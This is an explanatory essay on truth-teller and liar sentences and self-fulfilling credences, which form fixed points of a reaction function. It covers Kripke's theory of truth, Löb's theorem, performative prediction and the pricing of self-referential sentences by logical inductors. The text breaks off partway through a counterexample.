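# Truth-teller sentences and self-fulfilling beliefs: which credence to hold when several are self-consistent

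## Claims whose truth depends on how strongly they are believed

The truth-teller is the sentence "This sentence is true." The better-known liar, a puzzle dating to the fourth century BC, is the sentence "This sentence is not true." Call the liar L. If L is true, then L is not true, because that is its content. If L is not true, then its content is correct, so L is true. Both assumptions lead to a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008), the source of this derivation, classifies the truth-teller as self-referential but not paradoxical, so self-reference alone does not produce the contradiction.

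We can call the truth-teller true or false without contradiction, and no fact outside the sentence favours either verdict. Its status differs between theories of truth.

Ordinary claims about the world can have the same structure if their truth depends on what somebody believes. In *Rational Feedback*, Grant Reaber imagines someone who plans to ask a classmate, Laila, on a date. Laila can tell from his manner whether he expects a yes (or she will ask him, and punish a lie). Suppose she will say yes if and only if he believes that she will. As with the truth-teller, he is right if he believes it, and if he doesn't, he misses no truth, because she says no. Now suppose she will say yes if and only if he does *not* believe that she will. She then refuses if he believes it and accepts if he doesn't, so every attitude undermines itself, much as with the liar. Reaber calls a situation in which no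 attitude is rational a "theoretical dilemma".

### Credence, chance and fixed points

A *credence* is a degree of belief in a claim, given as a number from 0 (certainty that the claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). The *chance* of a claim is its objective probability, such as the 1/2 chance that a fair coin lands heads. The coin's chance doesn't depend on what anyone believes, but in Reaber's set-up the chance of a claim depends on a person's credence in it. A mind reader measures the person's credence x in a claim A at a time t, then arranges for A to have the chance f(x) at a later time u. The rule f, called the *reaction function*, gives the chance of the claim for each credence someone might hold in it. The person knows this rule in advance.

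A *fixed point*, or self-consistent credence, is a number x with f(x) = x. Suppose that f(0.3) = 0.6. Someone who holds credence 0.3 thereby gives the claim a chance of 0.6, so their credence is too low. If f(0.6) is also 0.6, someone who holds credence 0.6 gives the claim a chance equal to their credence. On a graph of f, the fixed points lie where the curve meets the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right.

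A published forecast also has a reaction function, which depends on the announced number instead of a privately held one, so a mind reader isn't essential to the example.

### Four small cases

| Case | Reaction function | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | f(x) = 1 − x | 1/2 |
| Threshold truth-teller | f(x) = 1 if x is at least 1/2, otherwise 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Leap | f(x) = x | every number from 0 to 1 |
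| Threshold liar | f(x) = 0 if x is at least 1/2, otherwise 1 | none |

In the philosopher Hilary Greaves's Promotion case, Alice hopes for a promotion from an insecure boss who prefers staff who lack confidence, and she cannot hide how confident she feels. Her chance of promotion is 1 minus her credence that she will get it. If she is 90% confident, her chance is 10%; if she is 20% confident, it is 80%. The two numbers agree only at 50%, so that is the only self-consistent credence.

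The threshold truth-teller is a sentence that is true if and only if a particular reasoner has a credence of at least 1/2 in it. If the reasoner's credence is 0.7, the sentence is true, so its chance is 1 and the credence is too low. If the credence is 0.2, the sentence is false and the credence is too high. Only credences of 0 and 1 match the chance they produce. Unlike the plain truth-teller, this sentence has a definite truth value as soon as the reasoner has a credence, but this does not settle which credence to have.

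In Leap, another example from Greaves, Bob is about to jump across a chasm. Confidence helps him, and his chance of landing safely equals his credence that he will. Any credence he holds is therefore correct, whereas most credences in the threshold truth-teller are mistaken. If Bob gives himself a 3% chance, he has no more reason to correct himself than if he gives himself 97%.

The threshold liar reverses the threshold truth-teller. Mahtani (2014), in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, discusses a version about a woman named Annie. The sentence is true if and only if Annie's credence in it is *not* at least 0.5. If her credence is below 0.5, the sentence is true and she should have been certain of it. If her credence is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false and she should have had no confidence in it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) replaces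 Annie with a reasoning algorithm, so the sentence is true if and only if the algorithm gives it a probability below 50% on a certain day.

The philosopher Caie used Annie's sentence against Bas van Fraassen's proposal that a rational credence must at least be capable of matching the frequency of truths among similar claims. Annie's credence cannot match it, because however many similar sentences she considers, they are all true if her credence in them is below 0.5 and all false otherwise. Unlike a liar sentence, though, Annie's sentence can be true without contradiction. A friend who knows that her credence is 0.3 can be certain, correctly, that it is true. Mahtani calls this a new sort of blindspot, in which other people can have the correct credences but Annie cannot.

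One might tell Annie to bring her credence as close to the chance as she can. Caie, replying to Mahtani, thinks that someone who ties rational credence to frequencies should say roughly that. Reaber rejects a similar proposal, partly because a closest credence need not exist. Suppose a credence of x makes the chance f(x), where f(0) = 1/2 and f(x) = x/2 for every x above 0. At 0 the gap between credence and chance is 1/2. Above 0 the gap is x/2, so a smaller positive credence always narrows it but never closes it. Reaber's deeper complaint is that it is "simply nuts" to hold a credence that differs from a chance one knows, and no less nuts when the difference is small.

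### Why a rational credence must be a fixed point

That complaint is the informal version of Reaber's main argument. The formal version rests on the Principal Principle, David Lewis's rule that someone who knows the chance of a claim should have a credence equal to that chance. Reaber uses a version of the rule for conditional credences. If a proposition about history up to time u, including the chances at u, entails that the chance of A is c, then a person's credence in A given that proposition should be c.

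Reaber makes three further assumptions about the person. They know the reaction function. They know that the time is t. And they introspect perfectly, so that they are certain what their own credences are. Write P for the person's credences at t, and c for the number P(A). Then:

1. P(A) = P(A | P(A) = c). The person is certain that their credence in A is c, and supposing something one is already certain of changes nothing.
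2. P(A | P(A) = c) = P(A | P(A) = c, and the chance of A is f(c)). The person knows f, so they are certain that a credence of c brings a chance of f(c). Adding this to the supposition again changes nothing.
3. P(A | P(A) = c, and the chance of A is f(c)) = f(c). This is the Principal Principle at work: the supposition now includes the chance of A, so the credence must equal it.
4. f(c) = f(P(A)), because c is just another name for P(A).

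The chain implies that P(A) = f(P(A)), so P(A) is a fixed point of f. By this argument, P(A) must be 1/2 in Promotion, and nobody can satisfy all the assumptions at once for the threshold liar.

Perfect introspection is the easiest of these assumptions to doubt. Dropping it leaves a weaker requirement, that a person's credence in A should equal the chance they *expect* A to have, averaged over what they think their own credence might be. This requirement can be met even for the threshold liar. Someone could have a credence of 1/2 in the sentence while thinking it equally likely that their credence falls just short of the threshold or reaches it. They would then expect a chance of 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0, which is 1/2. Reaber doubts that this helps much, since people can't choose exactly how their self-knowledge fails.

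### Why a continuous reaction function always has a fixed point

Economists approached the question of how often to expect cases like the threshold liar by asking about forecasts. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because any trusted and widely known forecast would change the activity it described. The forecaster could correct for the public's reaction, but the public would then react to the correction, and so on without end.

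Two papers published in 1954 answered him. Herbert Simon wrote about election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the predicted winner (a bandwagon effect) or the predicted loser (an underdog effect). Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices. They distinguished private predictions, which do not influence events, from public ones, which may, and asked when a public prediction can come true despite its influence. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*, both papers arrived at the same sufficient condition, which is that the outcome depends *continuously* on the prediction, without jumping as the prediction gradually changes.

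The 1954 proofs use Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which covers any number of predictions at once. For a single prediction between 0 and 1, the intermediate value theorem from school calculus is enough. The difference d(x) = f(x) − x is at least 0 at x = 0, because chances are never negative, and at most 0 at x = 1, because chances never exceed 1. If f is continuous, so is d, and a continuous function that starts at or above zero and ends at or below it must equal zero at some x, where f(x) = x.

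Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the argument as a drawing exercise. In a square with its diagonal drawn, one point is marked on the left edge and one on the right. A pencil line that joins them and stays inside the square must touch the diagonal unless the pencil is lifted. The threshold liar has no fixed point because its graph jumps at 1/2, where it would have had to cross the diagonal. A jump does not always rule out a fixed point, since the threshold truth-teller jumps at the same place and has two.

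A forecaster who keeps correcting the forecast may never reach the fixed point, even though the theorem guarantees that one exists. In *Reflexive Prediction*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) objected to a commentator who took the theorem to mean that the corrections in Morgenstern's regress eventually settle down. In Promotion, a forecaster who starts with 0.9 finds that the chance becomes 0.1, announces 0.1, finds that it becomes 0.9, and alternates between the two forever. The fixed point is 1/2, and someone who knows f can find it by solving x = 1 − x and announce it the first time.

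Knowing f is difficult, though. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that in Grunberg and Modigliani's market the forecaster must know every equation of the model, including how far suppliers will believe the forecast. If their degree of trust changes, so do the reaction function and the correct prediction. A self-consistent forecast may therefore exist without any forecaster ever finding it.

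John Barrow, in a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, objected that Brouwer's theorem, which requires continuity, cannot apply to discrete things such as choices. The objection has some merit for vote counts, since a candidate's share moves in steps of one vote and a stepped curve can cross the diagonal without touching it. But if no step is larger than one vote, some forecast will miss by at most one vote, which is accurate enough for most forecasters. The objection is more serious when many people switch together at one threshold. It is weaker for credences, because f gives a chance, and the chance of a yes-or-no event can take any value between 0 and 1.

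Reaber expects continuity because real measurement is inexact. A mind reader who cannot reliably tell a credence of 0.499 from one of 0.501 cannot make the chance jump between them. If a steep straight line between 0.49 and 0.51 replaces the jump in each threshold case, the liar has one fixed point, at 1/2, which resolves the dilemma. The truth-teller keeps its fixed points at 0 and 1 and gains another at 1/2. Reaber admits that the argument helps only someone who is *sure* the mind reader is inexact. Where it does apply, it removes the cases with no self-consistent credence but leaves those with several.

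### A startup with three self-consistent forecasts

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, makes the same observation about forecasts: the trouble with asking for a self-consistent answer is "not existence but multiplicity". The illustration is a founder who asks an oracle, a system that only answers questions, how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too. How hard everyone works, and how much money arrives, depends on the number, and the chance of success after a forecast of p is

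f(p) = p + (p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(−25p/12 − 25/36).

The long product in the formula is the forecast's error, which is zero at the fixed points, where p is 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9. The last factor is negative for every p from 0 to 1, so it adds no further fixed points. The curve is continuous and rises throughout, from 0.05 after a forecast of 0 to 0.95 after a forecast of 1, so no forecast makes the founder's success or failure certain.

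If the oracle gives no forecast, the chance of success is 0.4. This *baseline* would be the right private prediction, but announcing it lowers the chance to about 0.31. Correcting the forecast to 0.31 lowers the chance again, to about 0.23. A forecast of 0.5 is also too high, since the chance is then about 0.42, while a forecast of 0.85 is very slightly too low. A published forecast is correct only if it is 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9.

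The founder's question gives the oracle no basis for choosing among the three numbers. Heitzig remarks that whichever number the oracle reports, it is making a decision about the founder's world on grounds that she never supplied. The Principal Principle does not help, because all three numbers satisfy it. In the threshold truth-teller, the principle rules out every credence except 0 and 1 but does not decide between them, and in Leap it rules out nothing.

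The remaining question, which Reaber calls the *fixed point selection problem*, is which fixed points rationality permits or requires a person's credence to equal when a reaction function has several. The answer matters to the founder because she is nine times as likely to succeed after a forecast of 0.9 as after a forecast of 0.1, though either forecast would be honest and give the correct chance.

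## What logicians say about the truth-teller

The plain truth-teller also poses a selection problem, with only two candidates, true and false. Billon (2018), in *Paradoxical hypodoxes*, describes the liar as overdetermined and the truth-teller as underdetermined. Ordinary reasoning about truth proves both that the liar is true and that it is not, but it doesn't settle whether the truth-teller is true or false. Whichever value we assume for the truth-teller, we can conclude only that it has that value.

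The philosopher Peter Eldridge-Smith coined the word *hypodox* for a claim that could be true or false without contradiction and that no accepted principle settles. *Defusing a Paradox to a Hypodox* gives the everyday example of the 21st birthday of someone born on 29 February. That year has no 29 February, and a convention could put the birthday on either 28 February or 1 March without contradiction.

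Many paradoxes have a hypodox as their *dual*, which we get by removing the "not". The liar becomes the truth-teller. Russell's set of all sets that are not members of themselves becomes the set of all sets that are, and nothing seems to decide whether this set belongs to itself. *Set-Theoretic Hypodoxes and co-Russell's Paradox* (2024) questions whether it means much to call this case a hypodox. The axioms of set theory leave many sentences undecided, and it is unclear why the sentence "this set belongs to itself" should count as a hypodox when undecided sentences with no link to a paradox do not.

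### False, true or neither

Billon cites one defence of the view that the truth-teller is true, one of the view that it is neither true nor false, and three of the view that it is false. One argument for "false" is that a true sentence needs something in the world to make it true, and nothing makes the truth-teller true. Eldridge-Smith points out that the truth-teller has no "false-maker" either, so by the same reasoning we could call it true. A defender of "false" could reply that a sentence is false if nothing makes it true. That reply may be right, but it is a further principle about truth that needs to be justified.

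According to Billon, Chris Mortensen and Graham Priest argued in 1981 that we have reason to think the truth-teller is neither true nor false, because we can't prove that it is true or that it is false. But they also thought there was a proof that it is one or the other, and they concluded that it is a genuine paradox. Eldridge-Smith traces the contradiction to the principle they added, that the truth-teller is neither true nor false. This principle is the weak point, since few mathematicians would infer that a conjecture about numbers has no truth value from the lack of a proof or disproof.

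The truth-teller also threatens a more general principle, that two situations can differ in which sentences are true only if they differ in some other way. If it is acceptable to call the truth-teller either true or false, two situations could differ only in whether that sentence is true.

### Kripke's construction

Kripke's *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975) presents the best-known theory on which the truth-teller can lack a truth value. He imagines teaching the word "true" to someone who does not understand it yet. The learner's only rule is to call a sentence true exactly when they can assert the sentence itself, and false exactly when they can deny it.

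At stage 0 the learner has called no sentence true or false. At each later stage they apply the rule, using only their verdicts from the stage before. The table shows their verdicts on six sentences at each stage, with a dash where they have none.

| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Snow is white" | – | true | true | true |
| B: "A is true" | – | – | true | true |
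| C: "B is not true" | – | – | – | false |
| D: "A is true or T is true" | – | – | true | true |
| T: "T is true" | – | – | – | – |
| L: "L is not true" | – | – | – | – |

The learner can assert A by looking at snow. After calling A true, they can assert B, and after calling B true, they can deny C. They can assert D as soon as they can assert one of its halves, even though the other half has no value. ("Or" works this way in Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic, which Kripke uses.) But they can call T true only if they called it true at the previous stage, and false only if they called it false then. They started with no verdict on T, so they never reach one. They never reach a verdict on L either, because each verdict would require the opposite one at the previous stage.

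Later stages add verdicts and never overturn them. Some sentences get a verdict only after infinitely many stages. One example is the sentence that says every sentence in the endless series "A", "A is true", "'A is true' is true" and so on is true. After any such infinite run, the learner pools all the earlier verdicts and carries on. Eventually a stage must add no new verdicts, because the learner would otherwise run out of sentences to give verdicts on. At that point, applying the rule to the learner's verdicts gives back the same verdicts.

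Kripke calls such a set of verdicts a fixed point. A self-consistent credence is a fixed point in the same sense, but Kripke's fixed points cover every sentence in the language at once and may leave some without a value. The learner reaches the *least* fixed point, which means that every other fixed point contains all the learner's verdicts and adds more.

We can find the other fixed points by having the learner start with a verdict on T. If they call T true at stage 0, they can assert "T is true" at stage 1, so they keep their verdict. The construction then runs as before and ends in a fixed point where the truth-teller is true. If they start by calling T false, it ends in one where the truth-teller is false. Neither start leads to a fixed point for the liar. A learner who starts by calling L true must deny "L is not true" at stage 1, so L becomes false, and at stage 2 it becomes true again.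 Kripke therefore defines a paradoxical sentence as one that has no truth value in any fixed point. By this definition the liar is paradoxical and the truth-teller is not, though neither has a value in the least fixed point.

Kripke also picks out the *intrinsic* fixed points, which never contradict any other fixed point. T is true in some fixed points and false in others, so it has no value in any intrinsic one. Some other self-referential sentences do have one, such as "Either this sentence or its negation is true." That sentence is true in some fixed points and false in none. It has no value in the least fixed point, but it is true in the largest intrinsic one. Kripke finds the largest intrinsic fixed point of special interest because it assigns truth values to as many sentences as possible without an arbitrary choice.

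Kripke thinks the least fixed point is probably the most natural model of our concept of truth, but he is unsure whether there is any fact about which fixed point applies to ordinary language.

### Does a gap solve the problem?

Billon thinks that a truth-value gap helps with the liar but not with the truth-teller. If the liar is true, it is false, and if it is false, it is true, so it has a consistent status only if we allow a third one, "neither true nor false". The truth-teller can already consistently be true or false, so the gap adds a third option. Someone who says that the truth-teller is neither true nor false still needs a reason for choosing that status over the other two.

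For Billon this makes the truth-teller nearly as paradoxical as the liar. "This sentence is true" is grammatical and easy to understand, so it ought to define exactly one sentence with exactly one status. But the truth-teller's definition seems to pick out more than one sentence, while the liar's seems to pick out none. Billon concedes that the premises about definitions are a little less obvious than those behind the liar. One could also deny that every intelligible definition picks out exactly one thing, and say that the words "This sentence is true" leave open which sentence they define. Billon calls this position pluralism and suggests it to those who think that the liar's definition picks out nothing.

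Another response is that perhaps we should take the truth-teller to be false by default, because the only evidence for it is the truth-teller itself. Fitting (1994), in *A Theory of Truth that prefers falsehood*, works out the mathematics of this view without arguing for it. He separates the places where a sentence uses "true" from those where it uses "not true", and guesses the values of all the "not true" claims. Holding the guess fixed, he starts every "true" claim at false and changes it only where the rule for truth requires. He keeps the result if it agrees with the guess.

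All the surviving assignments are fixed points in Kripke's sense, and the truth-teller is false in every one because it starts false and nothing forces a change. The liar still has no ordinary truth value, and neither do two sentences that each call the other untrue. Kripke's theory has a fixed point in which the first of these two sentences is true and the second false, and another with the values reversed, but a preference for falsehood gives no reason to choose one fixed point over the other.

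Fitting notes that the same method works with truth as the preferred value, which makes the truth-teller true. His mathematics treats the two preferences alike. Neither family contains a fixed point that is intrinsic in Kripke's sense, because every fixed point in both families assigns the truth-teller a truth value. Fitting therefore redefines an "intrinsic" fixed point as one that doesn't conflict with any other member of its family.

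### Revising and counting

Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap's *revision theory* makes no final assignment of truth values. They hold that "true" has a circular definition. We can't use it to determine outright which sentences are true, but we can use it to revise any hypothesis about which ones are. Under repeated revision, the liar alternates forever between true and not true, like the forecaster's corrections in Promotion, while the truth-teller keeps whatever value we first supposed. The theory characterises each sentence by its pattern of revisions, and the truth-teller's pattern is the same whichever value we start with. As Billon explains, Gupta and Belnap can therefore say something definite about the truth-teller without positing a brute difference between situations that otherwise match. Their theory accurately describes the truth-teller's freedom to take either value, but does not determine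 which value it has.

Jiang (2025), in *Truth and Dependence*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, classifies sentences by how many fixed points they have. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and let f(x) be the value that a sentence's content gives it if we suppose its value is x. The liar's function is f(x) = 1 − x and the truth-teller's is f(x) = x. These are the reaction functions of Promotion and Leap, restricted to two values. Promotion's solution of 1/2 is not one of those values, so the liar has no fixed point, and Jiang calls it paradoxical. The truth-teller has two, and Jiang calls it hypodoxical. A sentence with exactly one fixed point can be plainly true or false. "This sentence is either true or not true" has the constant function f(x) = 1, so Jiang counts it as true, whereas Kripke's least fixed point, with Kleene's rules, gives it no value.

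Adding a second sentence does not settle the truth-teller's value, because different sentences can force different values. One of Jiang's examples amounts to "Either this sentence is not true, or the truth-teller is true." If the truth-teller is false, the new sentence is equivalent to a liar and has no consistent value. If the truth-teller is true, the new sentence is true as well, so the pair's only consistent assignment makes both true. But "This sentence is not true, and the truth-teller is true" has a consistent value only if the truth-teller is false. Jiang avoids the conflict by requiring that every sentence on which a given sentence depends also have exactly one fixed point, which the truth-teller never does.

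### From "true" to "provable"

The freedom disappears if we replace "true" with "provable". Kurt Gödel showed how to code sentences as numbers, so that a claim about numbers can amount to a claim about its own provability. In Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, we can prove that the *Henkin sentence*, H, is equivalent to "H is provable in Peano arithmetic". Like the truth-teller, H seems free to go either way, provable and true or unprovable and false. Leon Henkin asked in 1952 whether H is provable, and in 1955 Martin Löb proved that it is.

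By *Löb's theorem*, Peano arithmetic proves any sentence S for which it proves "if S is provable, then S". H meets this condition because Peano arithmetic proves that H is equivalent to "H is provable". The proof for H is short if we rely on Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory that includes Peano arithmetic and has a computable list of axioms can prove its own consistency.

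1. Suppose that Peano arithmetic does not prove H. Then we can add "not H" as an axiom without causing a contradiction. Call the enlarged theory P.
2. P proves "not H", and H is equivalent to "H is provable in Peano arithmetic". So P proves that Peano arithmetic does not prove H.
3. The reasoning in step 1 is elementary enough to carry out inside P. So P proves that P is consistent.
4. P is consistent by step 1, so this contradicts Gödel's theorem. Peano arithmetic must prove H after all.

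The option "unprovable and false" looked consistent only because we had not worked out its consequences. The axioms and rules of Peano arithmetic determine what is provable, whatever we suppose about H, but nothing comparable determines whether the truth-teller is true.

Arithmetic has truth-tellers too. No formula of arithmetic defines truth for all arithmetical sentences, but some define it for a restricted class, such as the sentences asserting that some number passes a test a computer could carry out. Kripke points out that truth for this class is expressible within the class, which is enough to construct a truth-teller there. This truth-teller is an ordinary claim about numbers, so it is either true or false.

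Whether the truth-teller is true or false can depend on how we write the definition of truth. We can take any correct formula for truth in the restricted class and add the clause "or the sentence is the truth-teller built from this very formula". (Gödel's coding makes such self-reference possible.) The truth-teller built from the new formula is provable, because it satisfies the extra clause. The formula is still correct, since the only sentence it treats specially is true. If we instead add "and the sentence is *not* the truth-teller built from this very formula", the truth-teller is refutable and the formula is again correct. The two new formulas apply to exactly the same sentences, yet one yields a true truth-teller and the other a false one. The truth value is definite in each case, but it depends on a detail of the coding that is unrelated to what is true.

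### What carries over to credences

Not all of these arguments apply to claims that depend on somebody's belief. One argument was that the truth-teller is false because nothing in the world could make it true. But Laila's answer is an event in the world. If her classmate expects a yes, she says yes, and her answer makes his belief true. The argument therefore gives him no reason to expect a no.

Leaving a gap is also harder with credences, because withholding a credence can affect the claim, whereas withholding a verdict on the truth-teller in Kripke's theory does not affect the sentence. A reasoner with no credence in the threshold truth-teller falls short of its threshold and so makes it false. If the oracle refuses to give the founder a forecast, her startup's chance of success is the baseline, which matches none of the three self-consistent forecasts.

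Someone who has to bet on a claim cannot leave it without a truth value. They must name a price for a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise, and a price of 1/2 does not work as a truth-value gap. For the threshold truth-teller, a credence of 1/2 makes the sentence true, so a ticket sold at that price is worth twice what the buyer paid. A set of probabilities is closer to a gap, and such sets can have a least fixed point of their own, but the bettor must still quote a single number. If they want that number to be right for the threshold truth-teller, they have to choose either 0 or 1.

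## What a ban on exploitable beliefs settles and what it leaves open

Suppose the founder's oracle has to quote one price for a ticket that pays 1 if the startup succeeds, and has to buy or sell at that price with anyone who wants to trade. The investors treat the price as the forecast, so a price of p gives the startup a chance f(p) of succeeding.

At a price of 0.5 the chance is 5/12. A seller receives 0.5 per ticket and expects to pay out 5/12, for an expected gain of 1/12. A single sale can still lose money. But if the oracle made the same mistake about a long series of unconnected startups, a seller who risked a sixth of their money on each one would typically double their money about every 50 startups, and could never lose more than they started with. At 0.85 buyers have a slight advantage. At 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 neither side expects to gain.

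The betting test therefore accepts the same three forecasts as the Principal Principle and rejects compromises between them. The average of 0.1 and 0.9 is 0.5, which is wrong because the investors react to the average, not to the two forecasts being averaged. The average of 0 and 1 fails for the threshold truth-teller in the same way. In Leap, every price is correct, so averaging is harmless.

An oracle can also be exploited if it changes its forecast without new information. Suppose it announces 0.1 and later 0.9, and the chance follows the latest forecast. Each forecast is correct while it stands, but someone who bought a bet at 0.1 can sell it at 0.9 and keep the difference. If the oracle kept switching, they could do this repeatedly. To avoid exploitation, the oracle must eventually stick to one forecast, but it may be any of the three.

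### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) makes the ban on exploitable beliefs precise. Its goal is a standard for credences about mathematics, where a claim may be provable long before anyone finds the proof.

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used betting to defend the laws of probability. Someone whose credences break those laws will accept a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* repeats the philosopher Ellery Eells's objection that this standard is too strict for anyone who doesn't know every logical truth. For example, a credence of 1/10 that some distant digit of π is a 7 is sensible, but a bookmaker who has computed the digit can use it to take your money for certain.

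Logical induction relaxes the standard by considering only betting strategies that a computer can work out quickly, and only gains that grow without limit. On each day n, the reasoner sets prices for tickets on sentences in a formal language, such as the language of Peano arithmetic. Each day, a slow theorem prover adds a finite number of sentences to its list of theorems. *Traders* are programs that compute how many tickets to buy or sell, given all the prices so far. An *efficient* trader produces its strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

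Some tickets never pay out because the theorem prover will never prove or disprove their sentences. The definition therefore values a trader's tickets and cash under every assignment of truth values that is consistent with the theorems proved so far. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader buys ten tickets for A at 0.2 each and ten for B at 0.3 each, for a total of 5. Once the theorem prover has listed "A or B", the tickets are worth at least 10 under every remaining assignment, so the trader has a profit of at least 5.

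A trader *exploits* the prices if these valuations, taken over all days and all remaining assignments, never fall below some fixed loss but rise without limit. Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5 and a trader buys one ticket a day. The trader's possible losses grow only until the theorem prover lists the sentence, and from then on the trader gains 0.5 a day. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits its prices.

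Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is a computable logical inductor for every theorem prover. Their algorithm combines the traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day, and then looks for prices at which this large trader has nothing to gain. The trades and the prices depend on each other, much as a public forecast and the public's reaction do. The solution again uses Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which requires continuity, so the amounts that a trader orders may not jump as the prices gradually change.

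If trades did not have to vary continuously with price, a trader could buy the threshold liar at every price below 1/2 and sell it at every other price, so there would be no price at which the trader stopped trading. A continuous trader who buys at a low price and sells at a high one must do neither at some price in between. In effect, continuous traders see prices with limited precision, like Reaber's inexact mind reader.

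The criterion restricts prices only in the long run, because a logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on finitely many days. It therefore does not restrict the price of a single truth-teller on a single day. To get a result about truth-tellers, we need an infinite sequence of them, one for each day.

The basic result about such sequences is *provability induction*. If a program can quickly write down a sequence of provable sentences, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 1, however long the proofs take to arrive. Otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy a ticket when the price is below, say, 0.99, wait for the proof, and reinvest the proceeds. If the sentences are all disprovable, the price tends to 0.

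### A liar for every day

For any threshold p strictly between 0 and 1, we can use Gödel's coding to construct, for each day n, a sentence Lₙ that is true if and only if its own price on day n is below p. The *Paradox Resistance* theorem implies that the price of Lₙ on day n tends to p.

The proof uses *affine provability induction*, a stronger form of provability induction in which the number of tickets may depend continuously on the day's prices. Let x be the price of Lₙ on day n, and let Lₙ have the value 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Let w be a weight that is 0 when x ≥ p, 1 when x ≤ p − 1/n, and linear in between.

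1. The product w × (1 − Lₙ) is always 0. If x is at least p, then w is 0. If x is below p, then Lₙ is true and 1 − Lₙ is 0.
2. By affine provability induction, prices must come to respect this pattern, so w × (1 − x) tends to 0.
3. Suppose x were below p by some fixed margin on infinitely many days. On all but finitely many of those days w would be 1, and 1 − x would be greater than 1 − p. The product would not tend to 0, so this can't happen.
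4. Now let v be the mirror-image weight, which is positive only when x is above p. The product v × Lₙ is always 0, so v × x tends to 0. This rules out a price that is above p by a fixed margin on infinitely many days.

The threshold liar has no self-consistent credence, but a logical inductor still prices it in a definite way. When p = 0.8, the price comes so close to 0.8 that no efficient trader can profit by predicting which side of 0.8 it falls on. Another theorem, *recurring unbiasedness*, implies that the share of true sentences among those so far comes arbitrarily close to 80% again and again. A ticket that costs about 0.8 and pays out about 80% of the time is a fair bet for someone who can't tell which tickets will win.

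Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a case in which a friend has a precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely it is that your credence in this very claim will be below 80% at exactly 10am tomorrow. Confidence either way undermines itself, as it did for Annie, so the best you can do is keep your credence so close to 80% that you don't know whether the scanner will measure it as above or below.

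### A truth-teller for every day

We can repeat the proof with the inequality reversed. Let Tₙ be a sentence that is true if and only if its own price on day n is *at least* p. We derive what follows from the theorems in *Logical Induction*, which does not state it as a theorem.

Let x be the price of Tₙ on day n, with the same weights as before. When x is below p, Tₙ is false, so w × Tₙ is always 0 and w × x must tend to 0. If x is below p by a fixed margin on infinitely many days, w is eventually 1 on those days, so x must tend to 0 on them. When x is above p, Tₙ is true, so v × (1 − Tₙ) is always 0 and v × (1 − x) must tend to 0. If x is above p by a fixed margin on infinitely many days, x must tend to 1 on those days.

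The only possible *limit points* of the price, meaning values that it comes arbitrarily close to on infinitely many days, are therefore 0, p and 1. The derivation does not show that the price settles on one of them. Consistently with these theorems, a reasoner could price the truth-tellers near 0 on even days and near 1 on odd days.

The value p can be a limit point of the price only if the price is at least p on infinitely many days and below p on infinitely many others. If the price were at least p from some day on, every later Tₙ would be provably true, since we could compute the price, and by provability induction the price would tend to 1. If the price were below p from some day on, every later Tₙ would be disprovable and the price would tend to 0.

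If the price tended to the threshold p, recurring unbiasedness would also limit how often it could fall on each side of p. With a threshold of 0.8, the share of days so far on which the price was at least 0.8 would have to come arbitrarily close to 80% again and again. Efficient traders would also have to be unable to profit from guessing which side the price would fall on.

These arguments don't establish that any logical inductor behaves this way. One reason for doubt is that trading near p pushes the liar's price back towards p but pushes the truth-teller's price away from it. This is not decisive, because the algorithm in *Logical Induction* computes what the traders would do at different prices and picks prices that leave them nothing to gain, instead of letting prices drift until they settle. An unstable equilibrium could leave the traders nothing to gain, just as a stable one could.

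Cases with a continuous reaction function f are simpler. Here a ticket for day n replaces the sentence and pays f(x), where x is the ticket's own price on that day. The version of provability induction for expected values implies that x − f(x) tends to 0. With the startup's function, the only possible limit points of the price are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. With Promotion's function, the price must tend to 1/2. With Leap's function, the ticket always pays its own price, so a trader can't profit from these tickets under any sequence of prices.

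### Different inductors, different prices

When several credences are self-consistent, the criterion does not require any particular one. Proofs about logical inductors usually assume that the prices lack some good property and then describe a trader who would profit from the defect. This method cannot be used to choose between self-consistent prices, because none of them offers a profit.

Each algorithm does produce particular prices. In the algorithm from *Logical Induction*, the prices depend on how much weight each trading program gets, and a different weighting can lead to a different fixed point. Nothing about the truth-tellers makes one weighting better than another. Similarly, the truth value of the arithmetical truth-teller depended on how we wrote the definition of truth.

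Asking what the reasoner will think later doesn't help choose between self-consistent credences. A logical inductor learns to set its current price for a sentence equal to the price it expects at a given later date. Some truth-tellers are about prices at a later date. If an inductor always prices these near 1 on that date, it will learn to price them near 1 beforehand, and they will all turn out true. If it always prices them near 0 on that date, it will learn to price them near 0 beforehand, and they will all turn out false. The inductor's trust in its later prices is justified in both cases.

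We might hope to avoid the choice by averaging the prices of several inductors, but the set of logical inductors is not convex, which means that the average of two of them need not be a logical inductor. A counterexample uses the daily liars with a threshold of 1/2:

- Let A be any logical inductor, and let Lₙ be true if and only if *A's* price for Lₙ on day n is below 1/2. By Paradox Resistance, A's price for Lₙ on day n tends to 1/2.
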